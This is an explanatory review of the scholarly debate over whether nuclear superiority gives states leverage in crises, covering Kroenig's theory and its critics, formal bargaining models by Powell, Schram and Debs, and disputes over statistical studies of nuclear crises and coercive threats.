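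Glaser's view of nuclear damage is close to the levelling-off curve. In the roundtable, he argues that once tens of warheads have hit major American cities and transport hubs, and certainly once hundreds have, any further difference is likely to be illusory. Simple estimates count prompt deaths from the blast but leave out many deaths from fire and fallout and, more importantly, the possible collapse of society. A modern economy that lost its energy and communication systems, main ports and many of its largest cities might never recover, and more warheads would then add little damage. Glaser knew of no comprehensive unclassified study of this question, so nobody in the debate could say with much confidence where the curve levels off.

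Climate effects could also flatten the curve. Glaser cites the climate scientists Alan Robock and Owen Brian Toon, who wrote in *Self-assured destruction* that modern models confirm the theory of nuclear winter, in which a large nuclear war cools the planet, and that the effects would last for more than a decade. These effects would weaken Kroenig's argument in a second way, because smoke from B's burning cities would also ruin A's harvests, so A's larger arsenal might increase A's own losses.

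Kroenig replied that even early proponents of nuclear winter had disavowed their claims, and cited a 2018 study by Jon Reisner and colleagues that found no such effect. But the study's title makes clear that it was about a regional exchange, so it can't settle what would happen in a war between the United States and Russia, the case on which Kroenig and Glaser disagree most.

Kroenig mainly answers that Glaser never justifies a threshold. He asks why officials would stop caring about their citizens' lives after the first few hundred explosions, when millions would still be alive. Glaser thinks the survivors might face misery, famine and disease, but Kroenig says he would still prefer a chance at survival for himself and others. Kroenig also asks what constant risk leaders would accept once damage passed Glaser's threshold. He argues that it could not be zero, since both superpowers ran some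 risk of nuclear war at the height of the Cold War. But Glaser's position is compatible with a constant risk above zero, since resolve levels off at 1.5% if damage levels off at 1,000 units.

Kroenig also appeals to Occam's razor, arguing that it is simpler to assume that leaders keep growing more cautious as they have more to lose. This is reasonable, and he is probably right that the curve never becomes perfectly flat, but a slight upward slope gives his argument little support. If A would suffer 1,000 units of damage and B 1,100, their resolve is 1.49% and 1.36%. B's resolve would equal A's if B cared slightly more about the dispute, with a cost of submitting of 11.5 instead of 10. Superiority would then hardly ever matter in practice, because few real disputes are so evenly balanced.

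Fitzsimmons illustrates this problem with two possible wars, one that would kill 50 million Americans and another that would kill 70 million. No one would call the difference irrelevant, he writes, but superiority makes a state bolder only if some dispute could be worth 50 million deaths and not 70 million. He doubts that such a dispute could exist. This test is too strict, because a state in a crisis accepts only a risk of those deaths. With the same stakes, a government that would run a 1.4% risk of losing 70 million people should run about a 2% risk of losing 50 million.

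But probably no leader could act on so small a difference. Schelling argued that nobody at the brink can tell exactly how dangerous the next step is, and a president who can't tell a 1.4% risk from a 2% risk will not become bolder because one is acceptable and the other isn't. Glaser similarly argues that even if a reasonable measure showed that the United States would suffer less than its enemy, both losses would be so large and unprecedented that leaders might give the difference no political weight. He thinks history can tell us little about this because governments have had almost no experience of such decisions. Kroenig disagrees and points to American officials who kept worrying about the nuclear balance when the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads.

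### How much of the argument is new

Glaser accepts that the side that would suffer less has an advantage when the difference in damage is real, but he calls this point "hardly surprising or unknown". In ordinary bargaining theory, both power and interests affect who gets what. Mutual assured destruction is an extreme case in which neither side can inflict meaningfully more damage than the other, so only interests affect the outcome. When one side can escape that condition, its power matters again. Jervis made a similar exception in 1984. According to Arms Control Wonk, he wrote that superiority gives little leverage "without the ability to protect one's civilization", which suggests that it could give more to a state with that ability.

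Kroenig's argument had several precedents. One was Powell's 2003 article, which included a formula for effective resolve. In 2005 and 2016, Glaser and Steve Fetter wrote that damage limitation could make the United States more willing to intervene against a state with a small arsenal, and could in theory help it bargain with China. Arms Control Wonk quotes an even earlier example from 1980, in which the strategists Colin Gray and Keith Payne argued that a good offensive strategy combined with homeland defences should hold American casualties to about 20 million, and that this should make American threats more credible.

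Kroenig replies that these were mostly remarks in works about other subjects, while he built a model and tested it. He adds that states in the standard bargaining model of war can choose to fight, whereas in his theory they can only risk war. He also says Powell explicitly argued that the nuclear balance does not matter in brinkmanship. That may be fair to Powell's 1990 book, which Kroenig cites, but it is a poor description of the 2003 article, where a state that would suffer less is willing to run more risk. Kroenig can fairly claim to have made the argument general and collected evidence for it, but the basic logic was already in the earlier work.

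Kroenig also claims a large concession from Glaser, that no American nuclear relationship today, even the one with Russia, meets the conditions for mutual assured destruction. If so, Kroenig's theory should be the standard model, and the theory of assured destruction would belong in history lessons about the Cold War. But Glaser wrote that one of the three rivals does have an assured destruction capability by the usual definitions. In his footnote, he said only that none of them would have one according to Kroenig's own calculations, because 12 destroyed cities is below the usual threshold. The two agree that superiority should help the United States against North Korea. They disagree about Russia because they differ on how much damage its surviving warheads would do.

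### Whose losses count

Pegahi's main theoretical objection is that Kroenig never settles what kind of loss should matter to leaders. He notes that American leaders who failed to protect their cities would face intense political blame. That blame gives them a reason to care about how many of their own people would die, regardless of enemy losses. If leaders instead want to recover faster than the enemy, they should care about the share of its population each side would lose.

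These measures can favor different states. In Pegahi's example, country A has a billion people and would lose 34 million, while country B has 100 million and would lose 33 million. By a simple count, B is superior because it would lose a million fewer people. But B would lose a third of its population and A only about 3%, and it is hard to believe that B would be bolder.

Kroenig replied that absolute and relative losses are inseparable in practice. The risk a state will run depends on its own absolute damage, and the outcome of a crisis depends on how the two states' willingness to run risks compares. This is how Powell's formula works, so the theory does not require leaders to take comfort in the enemy's greater suffering. But the reply does not address proportions. In the formula, $d$ is a state's own valuation of its loss, measured against its own stakes, so a count of the dead in two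 countries of very different sizes can't show which is more resolute. Pegahi's example is a good argument against using raw casualties to measure superiority, but not against the theory itself.

She also objects that Kroenig's figures are the costs he calculates with his own model, whereas coercion depends on the costs that leaders expect. His statistical work uses an even simpler measure, the number of warheads each side has. Kroenig replies that critics confuse the concept with the measure. He says warhead counts are only a proxy for vulnerability to nuclear war, and he strongly suspects that detailed calculations would almost always identify the same side as superior.

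This could be true and still not be enough, because the same ratio of warheads can give a state much more resolve than its rival or no more at all. On the levelling-off curve, a state facing 5 warheads has a resolve of 69%, and a rival facing 20 has a resolve of 21%. If they faced 500 and 2,000 instead, the ratio would be the same, but both would have a resolve of 1.5%. A researcher who knew only the ratio would expect the same advantage in both cases.

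### Warheads that survive

Lebovic doubts that any measure of nuclear advantage would be adequate. In his response in Shimko and colleagues' roundtable, he calls the usual measures "profoundly arbitrary". One could compare forces before or after a war, count damage in absolute or relative terms, and emphasise a state's willingness either to accept costs or to impose them. Kroenig did not take part in that discussion, though his earlier replies address some of these points. His theory is about the damage each side expects to suffer in a war, and he invites anyone who dislikes his measure to build a better one.

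Lebovic also argues that even a very strong attacker can't count on escaping retaliation. He calculates that if a highly effective attack hits an arsenal of about 15 warheads, there is roughly an even chance that at least one survives and a one-in-three chance that at least three do. If each warhead's survival were independent of the others', the second figure would be only about 3%. His numbers therefore make sense only if an attack that misses one weapon tends to miss several, as it would if it failed to find a submarine or a group of launchers. He thinks the possibility of a single warhead hitting the United States is enough, under most circumstances, to stop American leaders from striking first.

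This is a strong argument against starting a nuclear war but a weaker one against Kroenig's theory. Suppose the surviving warheads would do 100 units of damage on average. That is ten times the loss from submitting, so a deliberate attack would be foolish. But the attacker's effective resolve would still be 14%, far above the 1.5% of a state that expected 1,000 units. A state can therefore be too vulnerable to choose war and still outlast its rival in a crisis. To rule this out, Lebovic would have to show that leaders consider losing one city nearly as bad as losing fifty. Bundy's remark about a single bomb on a single city suggests that some leaders might.

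Lebovic finds an inconsistency in the American debate over Iran. Some people who praised superiority also warned that a handful of Iranian bombs would deprive the United States of its leverage, even though its arsenal would still be overwhelmingly larger. The levelling-off curve makes these positions easier to reconcile, because the first few warheads affect a state's resolve the most. The United States could lose much of its freedom of action and still have more resolve than Iran if the stakes were equal, but they would be far from equal if Iran's government were fighting for survival.

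Lebovic concedes part of Kroenig's case. In a world without misperception, bureaucratic politics or other uses for the money, he writes, a state is better off with more nuclear capability than with less. But he worries that a powerful arsenal creates illusions of invulnerability and tempts governments to act on them. In Powell's terms, a leader who thinks the country can avoid 90% of the damage, when the true figure is 50%, might accept a risk of up to 14% when only 3% was justified. That leader might well win the crisis, since the rival has to deal with the boldness whether or not it is warranted, but would run a much greater risk of disaster than the stakes justified.

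## What formal models find when the nuclear balance can matter

Leaders who overrate their country's defences may run too much risk, but even leaders who judge them correctly may end up closer to nuclear war. The resolve formula alone doesn't explain why, because it gives only the largest risk one state would accept. The risk the state actually runs also depends on whether its rival gives way, resists or stays out of the dispute.

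Game theorists analyze both sides' choices together by looking for an equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. The equilibrium outcome follows from the model's assumptions, but those may be wrong about what governments want or how wars escalate.

### Missile defence and the risk of attack

Powell's 2003 model has two players, the United States and a smaller nuclear-armed state that has started a dispute. The United States decides whether to intervene. If it does, the smaller state decides whether to back down or resist. If it resists, the two enter the auction in risk. Neither knows how much the other values winning.

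The key assumption is that missile defences reduce the harm if a crisis gets out of control but do not help keep it under control. This reduction in harm makes the United States act as though it were more resolute. As defences improve, it intervenes more often and its rival resists less often. The defences therefore give the United States leverage, as Kroenig would expect, but very little until they are very good. With moderate defences, it is still clearly less resolute than a determined smaller state.

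The risk of nuclear attack follows a different path. In Powell's equations, leaving aside the cost of conventional fighting, halving the damage that the United States would suffer roughly quadruples the risk at which it quits, as long as the risks are small. It also halves the risk at which the rival quits, because the rival now faces a tougher opponent. Suppose that without defences the United States would quit at a 1% risk and its rival at 8%:

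| Share of damage avoided | United States quits at | Rival quits at | Risk both run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| 50% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 75% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| 90% | 63% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The risk both run is the lower of the two figures. With no defences, the United States quits early and the crisis is fairly safe. With moderate defences, it holds on for longer while the rival is still almost as willing to take risks, so the crisis is more dangerous. Further improvements reduce the danger only once the defences are good enough to make the rival quit first.

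Both sides in this example judge the situation correctly, including how well the defences work. The United States runs a higher risk because disaster would do it less harm and it has a better chance of winning. Powell finds that defences raise its expected payoff even when they make a nuclear strike on its territory more likely.

In a real crisis, neither side knows when the other will quit, so the overall risk is an average over many possible opponents. Powell is especially interested in "rogue" states, meaning states willing to run more risk than most. In one of his cases, the United States thinks there is a 90% chance that its rival's resolve is at least 10%, while the rival thinks there is an even chance that American resolve is 10% or less. Leaving out the cost of fighting and the earlier decisions to intervene and resist, Powell's equations give roughly these results:

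| Effectiveness of defences | Chance of a nuclear attack | Chance that a weapon gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 10% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 18% | 1.8% |
| 99% | 35% | 0.35% |
| 99.99% | 6% | Almost zero |

Powell chose the inputs only to be suggestive, so these exact figures mean little, but his full model has the same pattern. The chance of an attack rises with the quality of the defences, peaks when they are very good, and drops below its original level only when they are virtually flawless. The chance that a weapon gets through also rises before it falls. The peak comes at a lower quality of defence when the rival is less determined.

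When Powell was writing, the reported design requirement for American missile defences was 95% effectiveness, with 95% confidence, against a small attack. William Perry, a former defence secretary, thought they might reach 80–90% on the test range within a few years but would do much worse in operation. If he was right, improving them would probably have increased the danger from a determined rival. In this model, superiority helps the United States avoid fighting, as Kroenig hopes, only when the advantage is so large that the rival gives in at the start.

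### The trade-off between military force and nuclear risk

The auction model leaves out military strength, but Powell added conventional fighting in a 2015 article. In that model, a challenger decides how much conventional force to use. More force gives it a better chance of winning if the war stays conventional, but always raises the risk of nuclear escalation. The defender can raise that risk further without changing its own chance of winning the conventional war. Powell calls the challenger's dilemma the power-risk trade-off, and *Threading the Needle* (2025), an article on conventional coercion in nuclear crises, uses the same term.

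A simple example shows how the trade-off works. Suppose winning is worth 10 to the challenger, losing a conventional war is worth nothing, and a nuclear war would cost it 1,000:

| Force used | Chance of winning if the war stays conventional | Nuclear risk | Challenger's expected payoff | Payoff if the nuclear risk triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 0.1% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Medium | 70% | 0.2% | 5.0 | 1.0 |
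| Large | 90% | 1% | −1.1 | −21.3 |

The challenger sends the large force if there are no nuclear weapons, the medium one if there are, and the small one if war becomes three times as likely to turn nuclear. Schram (2025) reports in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* that states in Powell's model always respond to greater nuclear danger with this kind of restraint. Schram thinks this explains the Kargil War of 1999, a limited conflict between India and Pakistan in Kashmir.

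The model is also relevant to the stability-instability paradox, the idea that secure arsenals on both sides make limited wars more tempting because neither side would rationally escalate to nuclear war. The paradox is strongest when a state can use a lot of conventional force without adding much nuclear risk. If even a small attack greatly raises that risk, the challenger has little reason to attack.

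The same arithmetic suggests how nuclear superiority could help a state that never makes a nuclear threat. If the challenger in the example could avoid 90% of the damage from a nuclear war, sending the large force would be worth 7.9 and sending the medium one 6.8. The challenger would then choose the large force, which would make it more likely to win. If the defender still fought, the risk of nuclear war would rise from 0.2% to 1%.

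*Threading the Needle* gives superiority a smaller role. It argues, using a decision tree rather than a full game, that limited conventional success can coerce a nuclear rival under two conditions. The challenger must be able to win within limits on territory, targets, forces and time, and its nuclear forces must be able to survive an attack. The rival must then choose between conceding and starting an escalation that would probably end in catastrophe.

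On this account, nuclear superiority mainly helps a target that has a large nuclear advantage but is losing the conventional contest. The target threatens to escalate as a last resort, and the challenger believes the threat because its own nuclear forces are inferior. The target's desperation on the battlefield would let it gain leverage from its superiority, whereas Kroenig expects superiority to make a state bolder from the start.

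### Why a short, lopsided war may be less dangerous

Schram drops Powell's assumption that adding conventional forces always adds nuclear risk. In Schram's model, a defender first chooses how strongly to arm, which determines its probability $p$ of winning a conventional war. A challenger sees this choice and decides whether to challenge, and the defender then gives way or fights. Both value the disputed territory or other asset, but neither would deliberately start a nuclear war over it. If they fight, either one side wins conventionally or the war turns nuclear by accident.

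The key assumption is that evenly matched armies fight for longer, and that a longer war gives more opportunities for accidents. An attack on a communications network, for example, may unintentionally threaten the other side's ability to retaliate. Schram supposes that a war turns nuclear at a constant rate $n$ and ends conventionally at the rate $\alpha/[p(1-p)]$, where a higher $\alpha$ means that wars generally end sooner. The probability that a war ends in a nuclear exchange is therefore

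$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha/[p(1-p)]}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $n = 0.2$, this is 4.8% if the sides are evenly matched, 1.8% if one has a 90% chance of winning, and 0.2% if one has a 99% chance. These figures are the same whichever side is stronger. A defender preparing to fight may therefore respond to nuclear danger by sending a much larger force, or a much smaller one, to keep the war short.

Schram gives the Soviet invasion of Hungary in November 1956 as an example of using larger forces. About 30,000 troops defeated the revolution in eight days, and Nikita Khrushchev later suggested to his son that the Americans might not have had time to respond. In 2019, India likewise sent 40,000 to 45,000 additional soldiers and police to Jammu and Kashmir as it ended the region's special status, which left Pakistan few ways to challenge the change.

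These cases are weak evidence for the theory. A government has many reasons to crush a revolution quickly, as Schram acknowledges, and India's reinforcements were also useful for controlling unrest among Kashmiris. *[Replication] Verifying Schram's nuclear-deterrence model* (2026), an AI-generated check of the mathematics, confirms the main derivations but finds that the preference for lopsided wars depends on the assumed rate at which wars end. If wars instead end sooner when both sides have more forces, nuclear danger gives both a reason to arm heavily. That seems to describe NATO and the Warsaw Pact better.

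A fast attack may also add to the nuclear risk because its opening is larger or because leaders must decide quickly, a possibility Schram leaves for future research. The model covers only disputes that neither side regards as existential, and a state about to lose its deterrent might well see its survival at stake. So the model does not show that a swift strike on a rival's nuclear forces would be safe.

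### When nuclear danger helps the defender

Schram's other main result depends less on how long wars last. To deter a challenge, the defender must have enough conventional force to meet two conditions. It must be willing to fight if challenged, and the challenger must expect to do badly in the war. The required chances of winning are

$$p_D = 1-\frac{\alpha v_D}{c_D+nN_D} \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_C = \frac{\alpha v_C}{c_C+nN_C}$$

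Here $v$ is the value each side places on the asset, $c$ is the rate of losses from conventional fighting, and $N$ is the loss from a nuclear exchange. The subscripts $D$ and $C$ stand for the defender and challenger. The defender needs a chance of winning at least as high as the larger of $p_D$ and $p_C$.

A higher nuclear risk $n$ frightens both sides, so it raises $p_D$ and lowers $p_C$. Suppose $\alpha = 1$, and for each side $c = 10$ and $N = 1{,}000$. If both value the asset at 10, raising $n$ from 0.02 to 0.03 increases the defender's required chance of winning from 67% to 75%, because the defender is more reluctant to fight and only a stronger army can make its threat believable. If both value the asset at 20, the same change reduces the required chance from 67% to 50%, because the harder problem was discouraging the challenger, and the higher risk makes that easier.

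On this reasoning, nuclear weapons made it easier to protect West Berlin but may have made it harder to protect places that mattered less to both superpowers. That weakens Waltz's argument that nuclear weapons reduce the need for large conventional forces. Schram also finds that greater nuclear risk makes war less common, which supports the idea of a nuclear peace, though some of that peace comes from defenders letting challengers have what they want.

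Schram doesn't analyse nuclear superiority, but the formulas imply that it could matter through $N$. If both sides value the asset at 10 and $n$ is 0.02, a defender able to avoid half the nuclear damage would need only a 50% chance of winning instead of 67%. If the challenger had this ability, deterrence would be harder. If both sides valued the asset at 20, a challenger able to avoid half the damage would be willing to fight unless it was certain to lose. As in Kroenig's theory, these effects require a difference in damage large enough for leaders to care about.

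Schram and Powell also disagree about how a defender can show that it is resolute. In Powell's 2015 model, raising the nuclear risk hurts the defender only if war breaks out, so a less resolute defender can easily copy the signal. A resolute defender can prove its resolve only by sometimes fighting. In Schram's model, a large army is expensive even in peacetime, so building one can convince a challenger of the defender's resolve without a war.

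### Better terms at a higher risk of disaster

In Powell's and Schram's models, a nuclear advantage can matter by reducing the damage a state would suffer. In *On Nuclear Superiority and National Security*, Debs (2026) also lets the balance matter militarily, so that a state might escape the nuclear stalemate. This is a fairer test of superiority because, as Debs points out, nuclear revolution theorists assume that the balance has no military importance before concluding that superiority is useless.

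Even in this more favourable setting, greater nuclear capability unambiguously improves a state's security only in the narrow circumstances where it does not add to the advantage of striking first and the stalemate is not already fragile. Otherwise, it may win the state better terms in peacetime, but only by raising the risk of disaster. Making one's own submarines harder to find would seem to meet these conditions more easily than getting better at finding the rival's.

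A standard bargaining argument, simpler than Debs's model, shows how the same change can get a state better terms and make war more likely. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and each will keep the peace only if its share is at least as good as what it expects from attacking first. Attacking first is worth 20 to A and 50 to B, so any division that gives A between 20 and 50 is peaceful. A then improves its forces until attacking first is worth 45 to it. A can now insist on at least 45, up from 20, but only divisions that give it between 45 and 50 keep the peace, so a small misjudgement about what the other side will accept could lead to war. If further improvements raised A's value for attacking first to 55, no division would satisfy both.

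When both sides have secure second-strike forces, attacking first has a large negative payoff for either. A could then greatly improve its forces without gaining better terms or endangering the peace, much as nuclear revolution theory predicts. Such improvements begin to bring better terms and endanger the peace when an attack starts to look survivable.

A nuclear advantage may therefore win a state concessions and also make it more likely to suffer a nuclear attack. The historical record would make such an advantage look better than it was, because the concessions would be visible but the extra risk would not, since no crisis has yet ended in nuclear war.

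## Statistical studies of nuclear crises and coercive threats

Political scientists have counted how often the side with more weapons got its way, because they cannot count the nuclear wars that bolder policies almost caused. Two articles in the January 2013 issue of *International Organization* reported apparently opposite results. Kroenig (2013) found that states with larger arsenals than their opponents were more likely to win nuclear crises. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, found that nuclear-armed states were no better at coercion than other states.

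### What the two studies counted

| | Crisis study (Kroenig) | Threat study (Sechser and Fuhrmann) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, 1950–2001 | 210 compellent threats by any state, 1918–2001 |
| Nuclear advantage | Having more warheads than the opponent | Having nuclear weapons, or having more than the target |
| Success | The state achieved its basic goals | The target complied without large-scale fighting |
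| Result | Superior states succeeded 53% of the time, inferior ones 15% | Nuclear-armed states succeeded 20% of the time, others 32% |

Kroenig took his cases from the International Crisis Behavior project's database. Some crises involved more than two nuclear powers, so the 20 crises contain 26 pairs of opponents. Kroenig entered each pair twice, once from each side, which makes 52 observations. The Cuban missile crisis, for example, appears once as an American victory and once as a Soviet defeat. A stalemate or compromise counts as failure for both sides, so the success rates, about 14 in 26 for superior states and 4 in 26 for inferior ones, add up to much less than 100%.

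Kroenig then used a regression to control for other differences, including conventional strength, second-strike capability and the stakes. Nuclear superiority was still associated with victory. He also found some evidence that stakes affect outcomes, which both theories expect.

Sechser and Fuhrmann used a dataset of compellent threats Sechser had built. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their later book (2017), they explain why they did not use the crisis database. About 85% of its entries involve no coercive threat. Studies that rely on such data also often count the 1991 Gulf War as an American victory, whereas the threat dataset counts it as a failure because Iraq rejected the American ultimatum and left Kuwait only after losing a war.

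Sechser and Fuhrmann found only ten successful threats by nuclear-armed states. Perkovich (2017) points out in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* that three of the ten are a single event, in which the United States, Britain and France made Serbia withdraw heavy artillery from around Sarajevo. Another is the restoration of Haiti's president in 1994, which had no obvious connection with nuclear weapons. States with a nuclear monopoly over their target succeeded only 16% of the time, compared with 33% for states without nuclear weapons. In 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995, Sechser and Fuhrmann also found that nuclear and non-nuclear states won concessions at almost the same rate, 35% and 36% respectively.

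These findings conflict less than they seem to. Kroenig studied confrontations between nuclear powers, many of them about deterrence, whereas most threats in the other dataset did not involve a nuclear rival. A nuclear arsenal might be useless for restoring a Haitian president but still affect how Washington and Moscow behave towards each other.

### Whether the superior side really won more often

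Sechser, Fuhrmann and Kroenig argued about both articles in a series of blog posts in early 2013. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that the superior side had won only ten of Kroenig's 20 crises, which they compared to a coin flip. But in their own table, eight of the other ten crises had no winner, and the inferior side won only the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961 and Angola in 1975. The superior side therefore won ten of the 12 crises that had a winner. A fair coin would split 12 tosses at least that unevenly only about 4% of the time. Kroenig (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, makes much the same reply, pointing to the 15% success rate of inferior states.

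*Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) makes a better objection, which concerns how Kroenig handled alliances. In 1961 the Soviet Union got its way over Berlin against the United States, Britain and France. The United States had more warheads, so this looks like a case against superiority. But Kroenig compared the Soviet arsenal separately with the much smaller British and French ones. He counted each of those two pairs once from each side, which produced four observations in favour of his theory. When Sechser and Fuhrmann credited allies with each other's weapons, the effect of superiority disappeared.

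Kroenig answered by citing the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain and France attacked Egypt without telling Washington. Dwight Eisenhower pressed them to withdraw while Nikita Khrushchev made nuclear threats against London and Paris. Treating the American arsenal as theirs in that crisis would be absurd. This is a good reason not to combine allied arsenals automatically, but it does not apply to Berlin, where the three allies were on the same side. Kroenig preferred to exclude states that had a nuclear-armed protector, and reported that his main result held.

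Sechser and Fuhrmann also objected to recording every crisis twice, comparing this to an exit poll that lists each voter once as voting for one candidate and once as voting against the other. Kroenig replied that researchers commonly study each participant separately because both sides may succeed or both may fail. That is a fair reason to record both results, but the second record adds little new information.

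Some of the victories in Kroenig's data also had little to do with coercion. In 1964 the United States helped fly Belgian paratroopers into Congo to rescue hostages from Soviet-supported rebels, and Moscow denounced the operation. Kroenig counted this as an American victory, though the United States demanded nothing of the Soviet Union. He defended including deterrence cases by arguing that the line between deterrence and compellence is often unclear. In Cuba, for example, the United States could be seen as defending the status quo or as trying to change one that the missiles had already created. But the Congo rescue was not a nuclear confrontation, wherever that line is drawn.

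### How uncertain the crisis result is

*Survivability not Superiority* (Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, draft of May 2013) first reran Kroenig's regression without changing any of his historical judgments, to examine its standard error, which measures how much an estimate might vary by chance. The two records of each confrontation are not independent, so a researcher has to group them in a cluster when calculating this error. Kroenig meant to do so, but a faulty variable sorted the observations into 17 clusters instead of 26, so some clusters must have mixed different pairs of records.

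Sechser and Fuhrmann had also found this mistake. Correcting it makes the standard error about 43% larger. Higgins and colleagues then made a second correction, because the usual formula tends to understate uncertainty when there are few clusters. The results are easiest to compare as p-values, which give the probability of finding an association at least this strong if no real relationship exists. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

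| Calculation | p-value for superiority |
|---|---|
| As published, with 17 clusters | 0.003 |
| With the correct 26 clusters | 0.039 |
| With a further correction for having few clusters | 0.072 |

One line of the draft misprints the last figure, 0.07198, as 0.7198. Kroenig and his critics agreed that the main result survived the clustering correction alone. The second correction raises the p-value above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Neither correction changes the estimated size of the effect. A p-value of 0.072 is still weak evidence in Kroenig's favour, but it is much weaker evidence than 0.003, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation.

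The result also depends heavily on individual crises. With the second correction, superiority is significant only if one drops the Angola crisis, which the inferior side won. Higgins and colleagues also repeated Kroenig's test without Britain and France, and the result was no longer significant under either correction. Kroenig defended that test a month before their draft, so his defence does not address this finding.

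### Changing a few historical judgments

Higgins and colleagues next proposed several changes to the cases:

| Crisis | Proposed change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Korean War, 1950 | Soviet victory instead of stalemate | The United States failed to force North Korea's surrender |
| Berlin Wall, 1961 | Drop France | France had no usable arsenal until 1964 |
| Congo, 1964 | Drop | The United States barely took part |
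| Six-Day War, 1967 | Drop Israel | The CIA thought Israel had no nuclear weapons yet |
| Ussuri River, 1969 | Stalemate instead of Soviet victory | Chinese troops stayed on the disputed island |
| Taiwan Strait, 1995 | Stalemate instead of American victory | China may never have meant to invade |
| Kargil, 1999, and the attack on India's parliament, 2001 | Neither side superior | Estimates of the Indian and Pakistani arsenals overlap |

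The case for dropping France is hard to dispute, since Kroenig's own data list it with zero warheads in 1961. Other changes are more debatable. Higgins and colleagues defend their view of Korea and the Ussuri River partly by citing the original crisis database, but that database lists the Taiwan Strait crisis as a United States victory, as Kroenig does.

These judgments substantially change the tally. On Sechser and Fuhrmann's list, the superior side won ten crises and the inferior side two. After the proposed changes, the Congo, Taiwan, Kargil and parliament crises no longer count as wins for the superior side, and Korea becomes a win for the inferior one, making the tally six to three. Nine tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time.

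Higgins and colleagues tested this more formally by assigning each change a probability of being correct. For each probability, they created 200 versions of the dataset, applied the changes at random and combined the results. If each change had only about a 5% chance of being correct, superiority was no longer significant even at a looser threshold of 0.10. When they left out the change to India and Pakistan, the chance had to be about 20%. These results are less damaging to the superiority finding than they may seem, because the p-value was already 0.072 before they changed any case, and a small increase was enough to take it past 0.10.

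A more basic problem is that the side with the stronger conventional power also had more nuclear weapons in all but two of the pairs, Angola in 1975 and Afghanistan in 1979. A regression is supposed to compare otherwise similar states that differ in nuclear superiority, but there are almost none, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how conventional strength affects crises. When Higgins and colleagues recorded only which side was conventionally stronger, instead of by how much, the p-value for superiority rose to 0.38.

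### Second-strike capability as a predictor

Higgins and colleagues found a more consistent relationship between winning and having an assured second-strike capability. It was significant at the usual level in all but two versions of their analysis, and close to significant in those. They suggest that a state whose forces might not survive an attack has more to fear from escalation, which gives its opponent an advantage it would not have against a state that can certainly retaliate.

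This finding fits nuclear revolution theory well, but Kroenig would also expect a state to do badly if its rival might be able to destroy its forces. The finding provides little evidence about two states that can both retaliate but would suffer unequally. It also comes from the same 26 pairs, and Higgins and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions about survivability or superiority from so few cases.

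### Threats that states never made

Kroenig (2013) thought the results from the threat data were so implausible that scholars should stop using the data. In the published analysis, only a show of force by the challenger consistently predicted success, and some of the additional results even suggested that weaker states were better at coercion. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied, reasonably, that scholars should judge data by how they were collected, not by whether the results are surprising. They also thought that weak states often resist powerful ones to protect their reputations or please voters.

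A bargaining theorist writing for the blog Duck of Minerva gave a neater explanation: stronger states demand more. For example, a strong challenger that could take 80% of a disputed territory by force might demand 90%, while a weak one that could take 20% might demand 30%. If each has an even chance of getting what it demands, their success rates are the same, but the strong state gains far more land on average. Neither 2013 study measures the size of the demand, so this objection applies to both.

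Kroenig soon returned to the threat data himself. Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (2014), by Kroenig, Hans Noel and Miriam Krieger, reports that since 1945 non-nuclear states have succeeded in 16 of 69 threats, or 23%, and nuclear-armed states in 10 of 49, or 20%. The gap in the full data is thus largely a result of including threats from before the nuclear age. But Kroenig and his co-authors were more interested in how often states make threats at all:

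| | Nuclear-armed states | Non-nuclear states |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | About 1 per 1,000 opportunities | About 1 per 16,000 |
| Successful threats | About 1 per 5,000 opportunities | About 1 per 69,000 |

They conclude that nuclear weapons embolden states to attempt coercion, which leads to more successes. The comparison is too crude to show this, because nuclear-armed states include the countries with the largest navies and the most interests abroad, while most pairs of non-nuclear states have neither a reason nor the means to threaten each other. The United States would presumably have made many more threats than Bolivia even without nuclear weapons.

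The same article's more persuasive evidence is that nuclear-armed states made all 49 of their threats against states with fewer nuclear weapons or none. Since the same countries were sometimes superior and sometimes inferior, national character is a less likely explanation for this pattern. Yet 42 of the threats were against states with no nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union made four of the seven against nuclear-armed states.

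The seven-to-zero split is still striking, because in any pair of unequal nuclear powers, both sides have the same number of opportunities to threaten each other. It suggests that governments give some weight to the nuclear balance, or to the conventional strength that usually accompanies nuclear superiority, before they issue demands. But the split concerns who makes threats, and superiority can embolden a government without giving it any leverage.

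### How selection can hide an advantage

*Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* (2023) examines whether nuclear superiority affects who starts a crisis. If it does, the resulting selection effect could badly distort any comparison of success rates.

Suppose country A has 100 disputes with a rival whose arsenal is equal to its own, and 100 with a rival whose arsenal is much smaller. Each rival cares moderately about 80 of its disputes and intensely about 20. The equal rival resists every time, and A wins half of the crises. The weaker rival gives way without a crisis in the 80 disputes it cares less about and resists in the other 20, and A wins eight of those crises.

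| | Equal rival | Much weaker rival |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 100 | 100 |
| Rival gives way before a crisis | 0 | 80 |
| Crises | 100 | 20 |
| Crises that A wins | 50 | 8 |
| A's success rate in crises | 50% | 40% |
| A's success rate in all disputes | 50% | 88% |

A historian who saw only the crises would conclude that superiority slightly hurt A, when it actually raised A's success rate from 50% to 88%. Selection can also make superiority seem to help when it has no effect. If A started crises with weaker rivals only over issues those rivals hardly cared about, it might win 18 out of 20, but it would have won just as many with an equal arsenal.

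Kroenig reports that his result holds after a statistical correction for selection into crises. Such corrections work best with a variable that affects whether states enter a crisis but not who wins it. Such a variable is hard to think of here, because stakes, military power and hostility probably affect both.

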